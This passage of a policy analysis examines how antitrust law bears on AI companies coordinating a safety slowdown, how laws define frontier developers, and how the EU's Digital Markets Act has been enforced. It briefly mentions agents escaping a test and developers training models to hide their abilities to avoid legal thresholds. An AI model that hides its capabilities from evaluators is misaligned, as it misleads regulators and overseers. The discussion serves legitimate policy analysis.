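Amodei asked the government to mediate, or else issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The industry seems to have wanted more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations might let companies discuss a waiting period but not agree on one.

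Congress has come close to passing something narrower. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in this year's defense policy bill. It had not become law when the subscribers sued, and by then it had powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing on September 15 that he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together." Ted Cruz's suggestion to executives who said they were about to destroy the world was "how about, don't." Politico reported both remarks, which Mark (2026) reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Cruz's answer is legally sound, because a company needs no exemption to stop by itself, but it doesn't address the companies' fear that their rivals would carry on.

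The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and noted that Trump would set the policy. The administration made the same accusation when it used the phrase "moat-digging", since investors call a lasting advantage over competitors a moat.

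Ferguson had said in August that competition between developers of language models was "pretty ferocious," and that he saw bigger risks in the supply of chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). This is consistent with his suspicion, because an agreement not to compete does the most damage where companies are competing hard. But his suspicion is more convincing when applied to a private agreement than to a law that exempts small developers.

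Hanley and Rao share the suspicion but accept that the companies need some way to talk about safety. They propose a structure for those talks until Washington has better leadership, so they object to the exemption but not to all cooperation.

Most of the antitrust experts on the panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them whether existing law was enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from an agreement not to compete, or whether companies needed an exemption or guidance. One warned that industries had a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought agencies lacked the expertise and perhaps, after *Professional Engineers*, the authority to trade competition against safety. The Chamber chose the panel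 and does not report how many people answered, so the answers are useful as a collection of arguments but a poor measure of opinion in the field.

Several of the experts suggested a business review letter, in which a company describes what it plans to do and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue. Such guidance is quick to write and easy to withdraw, but it does not bind anyone else. State attorneys general could still sue, and so could subscribers like those in *Buist*. Only Congress can reliably protect companies from such lawsuits, which is an argument for a narrow exemption.

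In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and this year they asked the public what should replace them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, urged that the replacement cover safety testing and technical standards for AI.

Companies may have more options under current law than they admit. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Under a 1984 law, for instance, companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit their liability to actual damages rather than triple damages. The law could help them study alignment together, but it was not written for agreements to do less research.

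The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense and gives participants a legal defense against antitrust suits. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the 2020 pandemic response. Officials must run the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive method would work, so the companies could not set the terms on their own. But the president would have to support a slowdown, and Trump does not want one.

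An American exemption would also not protect firms from EU law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that limit "technical development." *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) finds possible conflicts between Article 101 and cooperation on AI safety, and suggests ways to reduce them. The EU allows some agreements that promote technical progress and share the benefits with consumers, but not if they could eliminate competition in much of the market. A pact between all the leading developers would have trouble meeting that condition.

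### Four ways to slow down

The legal risk depends mostly on whether competitors have agreed on something and on what they have agreed to limit.

| What the companies do | Legal risk in the United States | Who could gain power |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | Very low | Its rivals |
| Several share reports of safety incidents | Low, if they leave out business plans | The members, if they exclude others |
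| Several agree on a 60-day waiting period | High | The members, if they control the terms |
| All obey a statute that requires the wait | Very low | Depends on whom the statute covers |

A company that pauses alone has agreed to nothing, so Section 1 does not apply, but it has to be a little careful about how it announces the pause. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The FTC has sometimes treated a public offer of that kind as an illegal invitation to collude. In 2006 it accused Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, of using a call with investors to propose an end to a price war, and Valassis settled. Anthropic has a better defense than Valassis did, because it was also arguing publicly for a change in government policy. A company that keeps its word and stops while others continue gives up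 power.

An agreement to share incident reports is usually harmless. If OpenAI told Anthropic how its agents had escaped from a test, Anthropic could fix the same weakness and go on competing. The reports would raise antitrust concerns if they also revealed when each company planned to train or release its next model. Each company could then slow down knowing that the others were too, without any of them promising to. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies about information sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

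Clearer rules would help. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) praise a former safe harbor, a set of conditions under which the agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of information. The best-known version, written for health care in the 1990s, required data from at least five companies, with none supplying more than 25 percent, so an exchange among four frontier developers would not have qualified. An article in Lawfare suggests modeling a new law on the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. That exemption seems a better fit because it depends on what companies share rather than how many take part.

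Even useful reports could strengthen the largest companies if no one else received them. A start-up outside the group would stay exposed to attacks that members had already learned to stop, and it might lose customers as a result. The group could avoid this by admitting any developer that accepted the same duty to report.

A private agreement on a waiting period is by far the riskiest of the four. A court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it without considering safety. The companies would ask for the rule of reason instead, arguing that judges have little experience with such agreements and that the wait restricts research rather than sales. They might get it, but they would then face *Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition endangered public safety.

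The companies could also coordinate through an auditor. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models, until they met safety thresholds. Each company could sign a separate contract with an auditor who ran the tests, instead of signing one with its rivals. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. He also points out that a pause needs firm commitments, checks and penalties to work, and that a plaintiff needs these same things to prove that an agreement exists.

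A private pact also gives its members the most opportunity to control rivals. Companies outside the pact could catch up during the slowdown, so the members would want them to join on the members' own terms. If Google and other cloud companies refused to rent computers to anyone who had not signed, they could force a newcomer to accept a pace that suited its largest competitors. Such a refusal would probably be a second antitrust violation, but the newcomer might run out of money before it won in court.

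If Congress required the same 60-day wait, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. They could also lobby for the law together, which the Supreme Court has protected since 1961. A state could require a wait too, but simply approving the companies' own arrangement would not be enough. The Court ruled in 1980 that private companies are protected only if the state clearly intends to limit competition and actively supervises them.

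The White House accord offers no such protection. It commits six companies to regular meetings on safety standards, but Congress did not authorize it, and the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval of an arrangement between competitors does not make it legal. The meetings are probably lawful if they stick to tests and security. If the companies used a meeting to agree on when to release their next models, Trump's signature on the accord would not protect them from antitrust law.

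Congress could also let the industry draft rules for a public agency to approve. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) suggests learning from FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the power grid. Such a body could use the companies' knowledge and would carry much less legal risk than a private agreement. But it would also give the largest developers a permanent role in writing rules for their rivals, so the agency would need enough experts of its own to notice when a safety standard was really a barrier to newcomers.

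## Which firms a limit would cover

If Congress required frontier developers to slow down, it would first have to define a frontier developer. The four main ways to identify powerful companies are by the computing power used to train a model, by revenue, by number of users, and by an official's or court's decision about whether a company has market power. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier law, SB 53, lists this definition among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

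| Law | Threshold |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York, from January 1, 2027) | The same two thresholds |
| AI Act (EU) | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. |
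| Digital Services Act, or DSA (EU) | An online platform or search engine averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. |
| Digital Markets Act, or DMA (EU) | A company had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It offers the same core platform service in at least three member states. In each of the last three years, that service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. |

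Core platform services are the kinds of service listed in the DMA, such as search engines, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing.

### Training compute

Engineers often estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each word fragment and D is the number of fragments in its training data. Each parameter needs about two operations to process a fragment and four more to learn from it. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion fragments would take 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold.

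Developers then train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. SB 53 counts this later training too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that training took another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would count as a frontier model.

The threshold already excludes some of the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that this figure already includes later training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong.

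Anthropic probably remains covered, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. A reply to backslashN points out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out the largest Claude models having used more compute than the threshold. But some of SB 53's duties apply model by model, including the duty to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. A leading model just below 10^26 would not need a report, though Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. The bigger gap is that SB 53 would not apply to a less careful company that matched those models without crossing the threshold.

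The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take

10^26 / 3^t

operations after t years, which drops below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a little over two years. backslashN worries that this would also undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters.

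A lower threshold causes the opposite problem by covering too many firms. In October, Sacks attacked a bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks and Kaplan can both be right. If some of the best models use less than 10^26 operations and ordinary start-ups will soon use more than 10^25, no single number will separate the leading developers from ordinary start-ups for long.

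### Revenue

A revenue test exempts start-ups, however much compute they use. According to JD Supra, New York's original law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The amended law uses California's revenue test instead (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Revenue is easier to verify because companies already have to record it for tax.

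But revenue doesn't measure how capable a company's AI is. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. Such a lab could train the most capable model in the world without enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer. If it used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, California would still require it to publish a transparency report, but not a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

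The test also lags behind fast growth. A lab that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

### Users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the threshold for very large online search engines at 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as one. Its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, public health and media pluralism, among other things. It must also submit to independent audits and give data to researchers (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

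The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, but many ChatGPT conversations never involve the web. The new duties should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but they may not apply when the person then discusses whom to vote for (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead, but platforms are often not liable for what their users post. Stan argues that the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were someone else's content.

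OpenAI must also assess the risks from systems related to its search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as one, which would bring the conversations under the duties. This will remain unclear until the Commission starts to enforce them.

Counting users also misses people who use a model indirectly. Someone who talks to a bank's chatbot may depend on OpenAI without ever opening ChatGPT.

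The same user numbers could eventually bring ChatGPT under the DMA. The law lists search engines as a core platform service, though not generative AI, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could become a gatekeeper. Investors value OpenAI at far more than the law's €75 billion threshold. But ChatGPT's search function opened only in October 2024, so it cannot complete the required three full years above the user threshold until the end of 2027.

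### A finding of market power

An official who investigates a company can consider facts that a numerical threshold doesn't capture, such as how hard it is for customers to leave. Antitrust courts do this thoroughly but slowly. The 2024 ruling against Google's search monopoly came almost four years after the US government sued, and in that time AI advanced from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

The DMA has a faster route, which lets the Commission investigate whether a company is a gatekeeper even if it does not meet all the numerical tests. The Commission considers the company's size, how many businesses depend on the service, the company's data advantages, and whether customers are locked in. It does not have to define a market or prove dominance, as it would in an antitrust case. The Commission used this route to reach Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in December 2026, about a year after it opened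 its investigations. It can also impose some of the duties early if a company will foreseeably become entrenched.

Investigators look for economic power, so five labs that compete hard might all escape the limit, even if each had a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Investigations also give officials more room to punish a critic than a fixed numerical threshold does.

### How the tests apply to four companies

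Consider four hypothetical companies:

- **A frontier lab** has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and several with 6 × 10^25. It has $20 billion in revenue. The search function in its chatbot is two years old and has 100 million monthly users in the EU.
- **A cloud company** rents out computers and hosts other companies' models but has never trained a large one. It earns €20 billion a year in the EU, almost all from businesses.
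- **A start-up** sells hiring software built on the frontier lab's model and has $30 million in revenue.
- **An open-weight publisher** has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and released it worldwide. It has $50 million in revenue and runs no service of its own.

| Test | Frontier lab | Cloud company | Start-up | Open-weight publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, frontier developer | Yes | No | No | No |
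| SB 53 and RAISE, large frontier developer | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DSA, 45 million users | Yes, for search | No | No | No |
| DMA, numerical tests | Not yet | No | No | No |
| DMA, investigation | Possible, for search | Possible | No | No |
| Antitrust ruling | If it has a monopoly | If it has a monopoly | No | No |

The cloud company's revenue is 40 times the threshold, but California and New York apply that test only to companies that have trained a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only host or build on other developers' models are exempt. The cloud company also has too few end users to meet the DMA's numerical test, since someone who watches a film stored on its computers is probably not its customer. The other three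 companies may all depend on it, yet only an investigation or an antitrust case could reach it.

None of the tests covers the start-up, although its software may decide who gets a job. The AI Act's rules on hiring software will cover the start-up from December 2027, because they depend on what the software does. Only the EU's test covers the open-weight publisher. The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

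An anti-monopolist would worry most about the cloud company, a civil rights lawyer would worry most about the start-up, and someone who fears loss of control over AI would worry most about the lab and the publisher, so no single test could satisfy all three. Real companies also combine these roles. Google trains frontier models, runs a large cloud and releases open-weight models, so several of the laws apply to different parts of its business.

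### Avoiding the thresholds

A company could try to stay below a revenue threshold by splitting in two, with one half training models and the other earning the revenue. SB 53 prevents the simplest version of this by adding up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a partner that invests billions without gaining control would not count. The DMA goes further and forbids companies to divide up their services to stay below its thresholds.

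Developers can also split a model's training. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26, but the law covers a developer only if its own training compute exceeds the threshold, so apparently neither company would be covered.

A developer could also train a very large model and use its answers to train a small one that is nearly as good, a method called distillation. New York's original law covered small models made this way if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The final version defines a frontier model by its own training compute, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate training data, so distillation is less useful for avoiding the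 EU threshold. None of these laws counts the compute a model uses after training, when it may spend hours reasoning about a single problem.

The hardest case is a model that its developer never releases. It has no outside users or revenue, so it doesn't count toward most of the tests. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a lab that trained and used a model only in California could ignore it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply only if a company puts the model on the EU market. California's SB 53 is stronger here because it includes assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, but only large frontier developers have to send the state summaries of these assessments.

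Better information about how developers use AI internally would help regulators write a test for that use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A law could apply to any developer whose AI did more than a certain share of its AI research. That would target recursive self-improvement more directly than a compute threshold does. But the regulator would depend on the company's own records unless evaluators inside the company checked them.

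### Keeping the thresholds current

An early version of SB 53 allowed quick updates to its definitions by letting California's attorney general decide by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

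California's technology department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, starting by January 1, 2027, according to an analysis for the state legislature. Kaplan's disclosure came less than a month before that deadline. The department can recommend a lower compute threshold, but only the legislature can adopt it.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is as capable as those above it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. This lets the EU respond faster than California, but it gives unelected officials more power over which companies the law covers.

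In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended that California set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). If the standards covered every company, developers would gain nothing by staying just under a threshold. But the start-up with $30 million in revenue would face fixed costs that are negligible for the frontier lab, unless the standards were much lighter for low-risk products.

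A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would use several measures of size, including:

- a market valuation above $10 billion
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than 500 employees working on AI

A lab with rich investors and no sales could exceed all four thresholds. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the measure would apply only if the company also had AI above a capability threshold, which a new state commission would define.

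### Testing capabilities instead

A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. For example, testers might ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes this method and says some developers already specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards. Lawmakers could use similar tests to decide which models a law covers.

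Such tests can be inconclusive. Suppose 8 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 14 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate rises by 15 percentage points, from 20 to 35 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about –4 to 34 points. So the model could be a serious danger or no help at all. A larger trial would give a clearer result but would cost more and take longer, and the developer might have a new model by the time it ended.

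Standard benchmarks are cheaper but go out of date. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so it is almost impossible to score much above 93 percent without cheating. A legal threshold of 90 percent would have exempted GPT-4 and would no longer separate frontier models from ordinary ones.

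OpenAI's proposed limits are based partly on perplexity, or equivalently on its natural logarithm, pretraining loss. Loss has no maximum score, and researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength. Kaplan welcomes the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without changing the model's loss.

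A confidential Anthropic proposal from October would test for harm directly, allowing the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These figures match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. They set how serious the harm must be, but someone still has to predict whether a particular model would cause it. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, argued in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected of them.

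Attaching legal consequences to test scores would also change developers' incentives. A company normally wants its model to score well, but it would want a low score if a high one meant a 60-day wait. Independent testers would therefore have to run the tests and look for signs that a developer had trained the model to hide its abilities. Laws that Newsom recently signed give California a start on this by setting up a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors.

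Regulators also cannot run expensive tests on every model, so they need a cheap way to choose which ones to test. Training compute is better suited to making that choice than to deciding which models should face stricter duties. A threshold of 10^25 operations would worry start-ups much less if crossing it led only to a short, publicly funded test, and the stricter duties applied only to models that turned out to be dangerous. Regulators would also need the power to test a model below the threshold when its benchmark scores or a safety incident gave them reason to, because any compute threshold will miss some dangerous models.

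## What dominant firms would have to do, and how such duties have worked

A law that identifies the most powerful companies also has to set out what they must do. A government can ban certain conduct, make a company share its data or its access to customers, review its mergers and partnerships, or split it up. The European Union mostly uses the Digital Markets Act (DMA), while the United States relies on its courts.

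How useful these tools are to a small rival depends heavily on when they arrive. Suppose that in January 2026 ten people in Lisbon start building a chatbot that answers questions using information from the web. They rent computers from Amazon's cloud, need to know what people search for and which results they click, and want to reach users through Android phones and WhatsApp. They have €2.7 million and spend €150,000 a month, so their money will run out at the end of June 2027.

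### Conduct rules in the Digital Markets Act

Among other duties, a gatekeeper must:

- rank other companies' services as fairly as its own
- let users move their data to another service, continuously and in real time
- let rival products work with its operating system as well as its own products do
- get people's consent before combining their personal data from different services
- let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere

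The European Commission checks compliance and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or 20 percent for a repeated breach. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commission has fined three companies a total of €1.59 billion.

| Company | Date | Breach | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | April 2025 | Kept app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers | €500 million |
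| Meta | April 2025 | Made users pay or let it combine their data for advertising | €200 million |
| Google | July 2026 | Favored its own services in search results | €460 million |
| Google | July 2026 | Kept app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers | €430 million |

The Google cases took 28 months, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Ordinary antitrust cases can take much longer. The Commission opened a formal case about Google's Android contracts in 2015 and fined the company in 2018, but Google's last appeal failed only in July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026).

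These fines are small for such large companies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in just over $400 billion in 2025, or about $1.1 billion a day, so the two Google fines cost it less than a day's revenue. A company that keeps breaking the rules faces a stronger daily penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily revenue. For Alphabet, the maximum would be about $55 million a day, which would add up to more than both fines after 19 days.

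Google had 60 days to comply. It had already begun testing changes to its search results, which the Commission called substantial progress. In September, Google said it would make Search worse in Europe to avoid further fines, according to *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines* (Washenko, 2026). Washenko hints that this is malicious compliance, or obeying a rule in a way that makes the rule look foolish.

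The search decision covers nine Google services, including a solitaire game, according to PPC Land. The Commission and Google are still discussing how it applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer questions directly. Those discussions are relevant to the Lisbon chatbot.

There is little evidence that rivals have gained. According to PPC Land, a University of Antwerp analysis found that the DMA had moved about six million EU users to the Firefox browser but left Google with roughly 90 percent of the search market. Six million is a little over 1 percent of the EU's population, and Firefox uses Google as its default search engine in most countries. Rules against favoritism can also help other large companies. In 2024 Google said that hotels were reporting up to 30 percent fewer free clicks to their own booking pages since it had changed its search results, while big booking sites gained.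 Google had an obvious reason to publicize this, but the effect is plausible.

Users have gained some real choices. After its fine, Meta agreed to offer Europeans less personalized advertising from January 2026 without making them pay. Jacobs reports in *EU is considering new rules for cloud and AI* that the Commission considers the DMA an early success. New options for users, such as Meta's, support that view better than the market shares do.

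### The cloud case

Until December 2026, the DMA covered no cloud service, because none met its numerical thresholds. On November 18, 2025, the Commission opened three investigations, which it announced in *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). Two examined whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should be designated gatekeepers anyway. The third, which is still open, examines whether the DMA's duties can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing.

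On June 25, 2026, the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, AWS and Azure qualified for designation under the Digital Markets Act. It confirmed this on December 8 in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, and the companies now have six months to comply. The Commission found that AWS and Azure were the EU's two largest cloud providers and had led the market for nearly two decades. Their proprietary technology made it hard for businesses to leave.

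The Commission's reasoning was partly about AI. In June it observed in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when businesses chose a cloud provider. AI was greatly increasing demand for cloud services, and AWS and Azure seemed to be keeping much of the new business. A company might choose Azure for its AI models and then find its other software hard to move.

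Only some of the DMA's duties fit the cloud well. AWS and Azure must let customers switch between the software services offered on their clouds and make customers' data portable in real time (Kirkwood 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). They also may not use business customers' private data to compete with those customers. Open Markets Institute Europe also lists interoperability among the new duties, but Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said on the day of the designation that the Commission was still checking whether to extend that duty to cloud computing (Stanciuc 2026, *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*). A customer may therefore find it easier to leave AWS but no easier to run one program across AWS and a rival cloud.

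The process will take almost 19 months, from the opening of the investigations to the compliance deadline of June 8, 2027. A developer that trained a new frontier model every 90 days would produce six in that time. If AI capability doubled every six months, it would grow more than eightfold.

Cloud computing changes more slowly than AI models do, and 19 months is short compared with the two decades for which AWS and Azure have led. But businesses keep signing contracts during the wait. A company that chose Azure for its AI tools in early 2026 may have rebuilt half its software around those tools by the time the duties apply.

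Amazon argues that the designation will deter investment and innovation in Europe, according to ITPro. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, sees no clear rationale for the designation and thinks it shows that the DMA targets American companies while sparing European ones such as SAP and Spotify. Both new gatekeepers are American, but so are their largest competitors. The Commission did not designate Google Cloud, which is third in the world with about 14 percent of the market, though Open Markets Institute Europe wants the Commission to investigate it. CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* makes the more practical objection that AWS and Microsoft must also follow the EU's Data Act, whose rules on moving data differ from the DMA's.

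The Commission may also lack the staff to enforce the new duties. The trade publication Capacity reports that the Commission had 19 people supervising the DMA instead of the planned 80.

The Data Act may be more useful to the Lisbon start-up than the DMA, because it is due to ban fees for switching cloud providers from January 12, 2027. But the start-up would still have to rewrite any software that depended on Amazon's proprietary tools. It might also lose discounts for using more of Amazon's services. Such discounts are one way customers become locked in, according to an OECD paper.

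### Sharing Google's search data

A search engine improves by recording which results people click. Google has far more of these records than anyone else, so the DMA requires it to share them with rival search engines on fair terms. Google started selling a dataset in March 2024, but almost nobody bought it. Rijo (2026) explains why in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*.

To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed more than 90 percent of distinct queries. Rivals could probably already handle the common queries that remained, so the filter removed most of what they needed. Google also released each quarter's data three months after the quarter ended, when the average search was 4.5 months old, too old to help with news.

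On July 16, 2026, the Commission ordered Google to provide daily records, with much more detail about location, from January 2027 for up to five years. Google must base the price on its costs rather than on what it thinks the data is worth. AI chatbots that search the web also qualify, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), so the Lisbon start-up could apply.

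Companies that receive Google's EU search data must pass external audits. But Google's rival DuckDuckGo complains that no outsider audits the cost and filtering figures Google reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). If Google overstated its costs, the price of the data would be too high for small buyers. The audits of data recipients are also a fixed cost, which a ten-person company will find harder to pay than OpenAI will.

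OpenAI may gain the most because it already has the engineers and customers to use Google's data. The order could weaken Google's hold on search and still leave two companies dominating the market.

Google sued in September and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order, arguing that the order "risks serious harm" to Europeans' privacy, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Sharing search data can expose people even when their names are removed. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name. Because AOL had kept each person's searches together, *New York Times* reporters identified a woman in Georgia from hers within days.

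The Commission's order requires several layers of anonymization and lets Google check whether a recipient poses a serious security or data protection risk. In a May letter to the Commission, Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, asked for close monitoring of the measures in practice. She also pointed out that the anonymization protects only the person searching. If someone types in a neighbor's name and an illness, ordinary privacy law has to protect the neighbor.

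American courts have imposed similar duties, but more slowly. The US government sued Google over search in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025. Google must give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how people use search, and supply them with search results for a time. It may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome or its AI app Gemini. A technical committee helps monitor compliance, and a court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying its order.

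The ban on exclusive Gemini contracts matters most for AI, because it stops Google from protecting its chatbot with the same tactic that protected its search engine. But Google may still pay phone makers to feature its products. Mehta also refused to make it sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government in February. The start-up cannot base its plans on American data while the appeals continue.

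### Reaching people through Android and WhatsApp

About 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. Google's assistant can start when it hears a spoken phrase and use other apps, while rival assistants have only restricted access to these features. A second order from July 16 requires Google to give rivals equal access. From July 2027, someone could start the Lisbon chatbot by voice and ask it to book a taxi.

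*Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google is also challenging this order, saying it would weaken vital security protections. The Commission says the order contains robust safeguards. An assistant that can read messages and act in other apps could do a lot of damage if someone hijacked it. But Google's own assistant carries the same kind of risk, so applying the same security test to Google and its rivals would be fairer than keeping rivals out.

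The WhatsApp case shows that ordinary antitrust law can be faster than the DMA. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to ban general-purpose chatbots from the system that businesses use to send messages. The ban applied to existing chatbots from January 15, 2026. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp. Meta said the chatbots strained a system built for customer service.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta AI. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the EU that month, and in February 2026 said it intended to impose a similar temporary order. In March Meta offered to let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months, for a fee.

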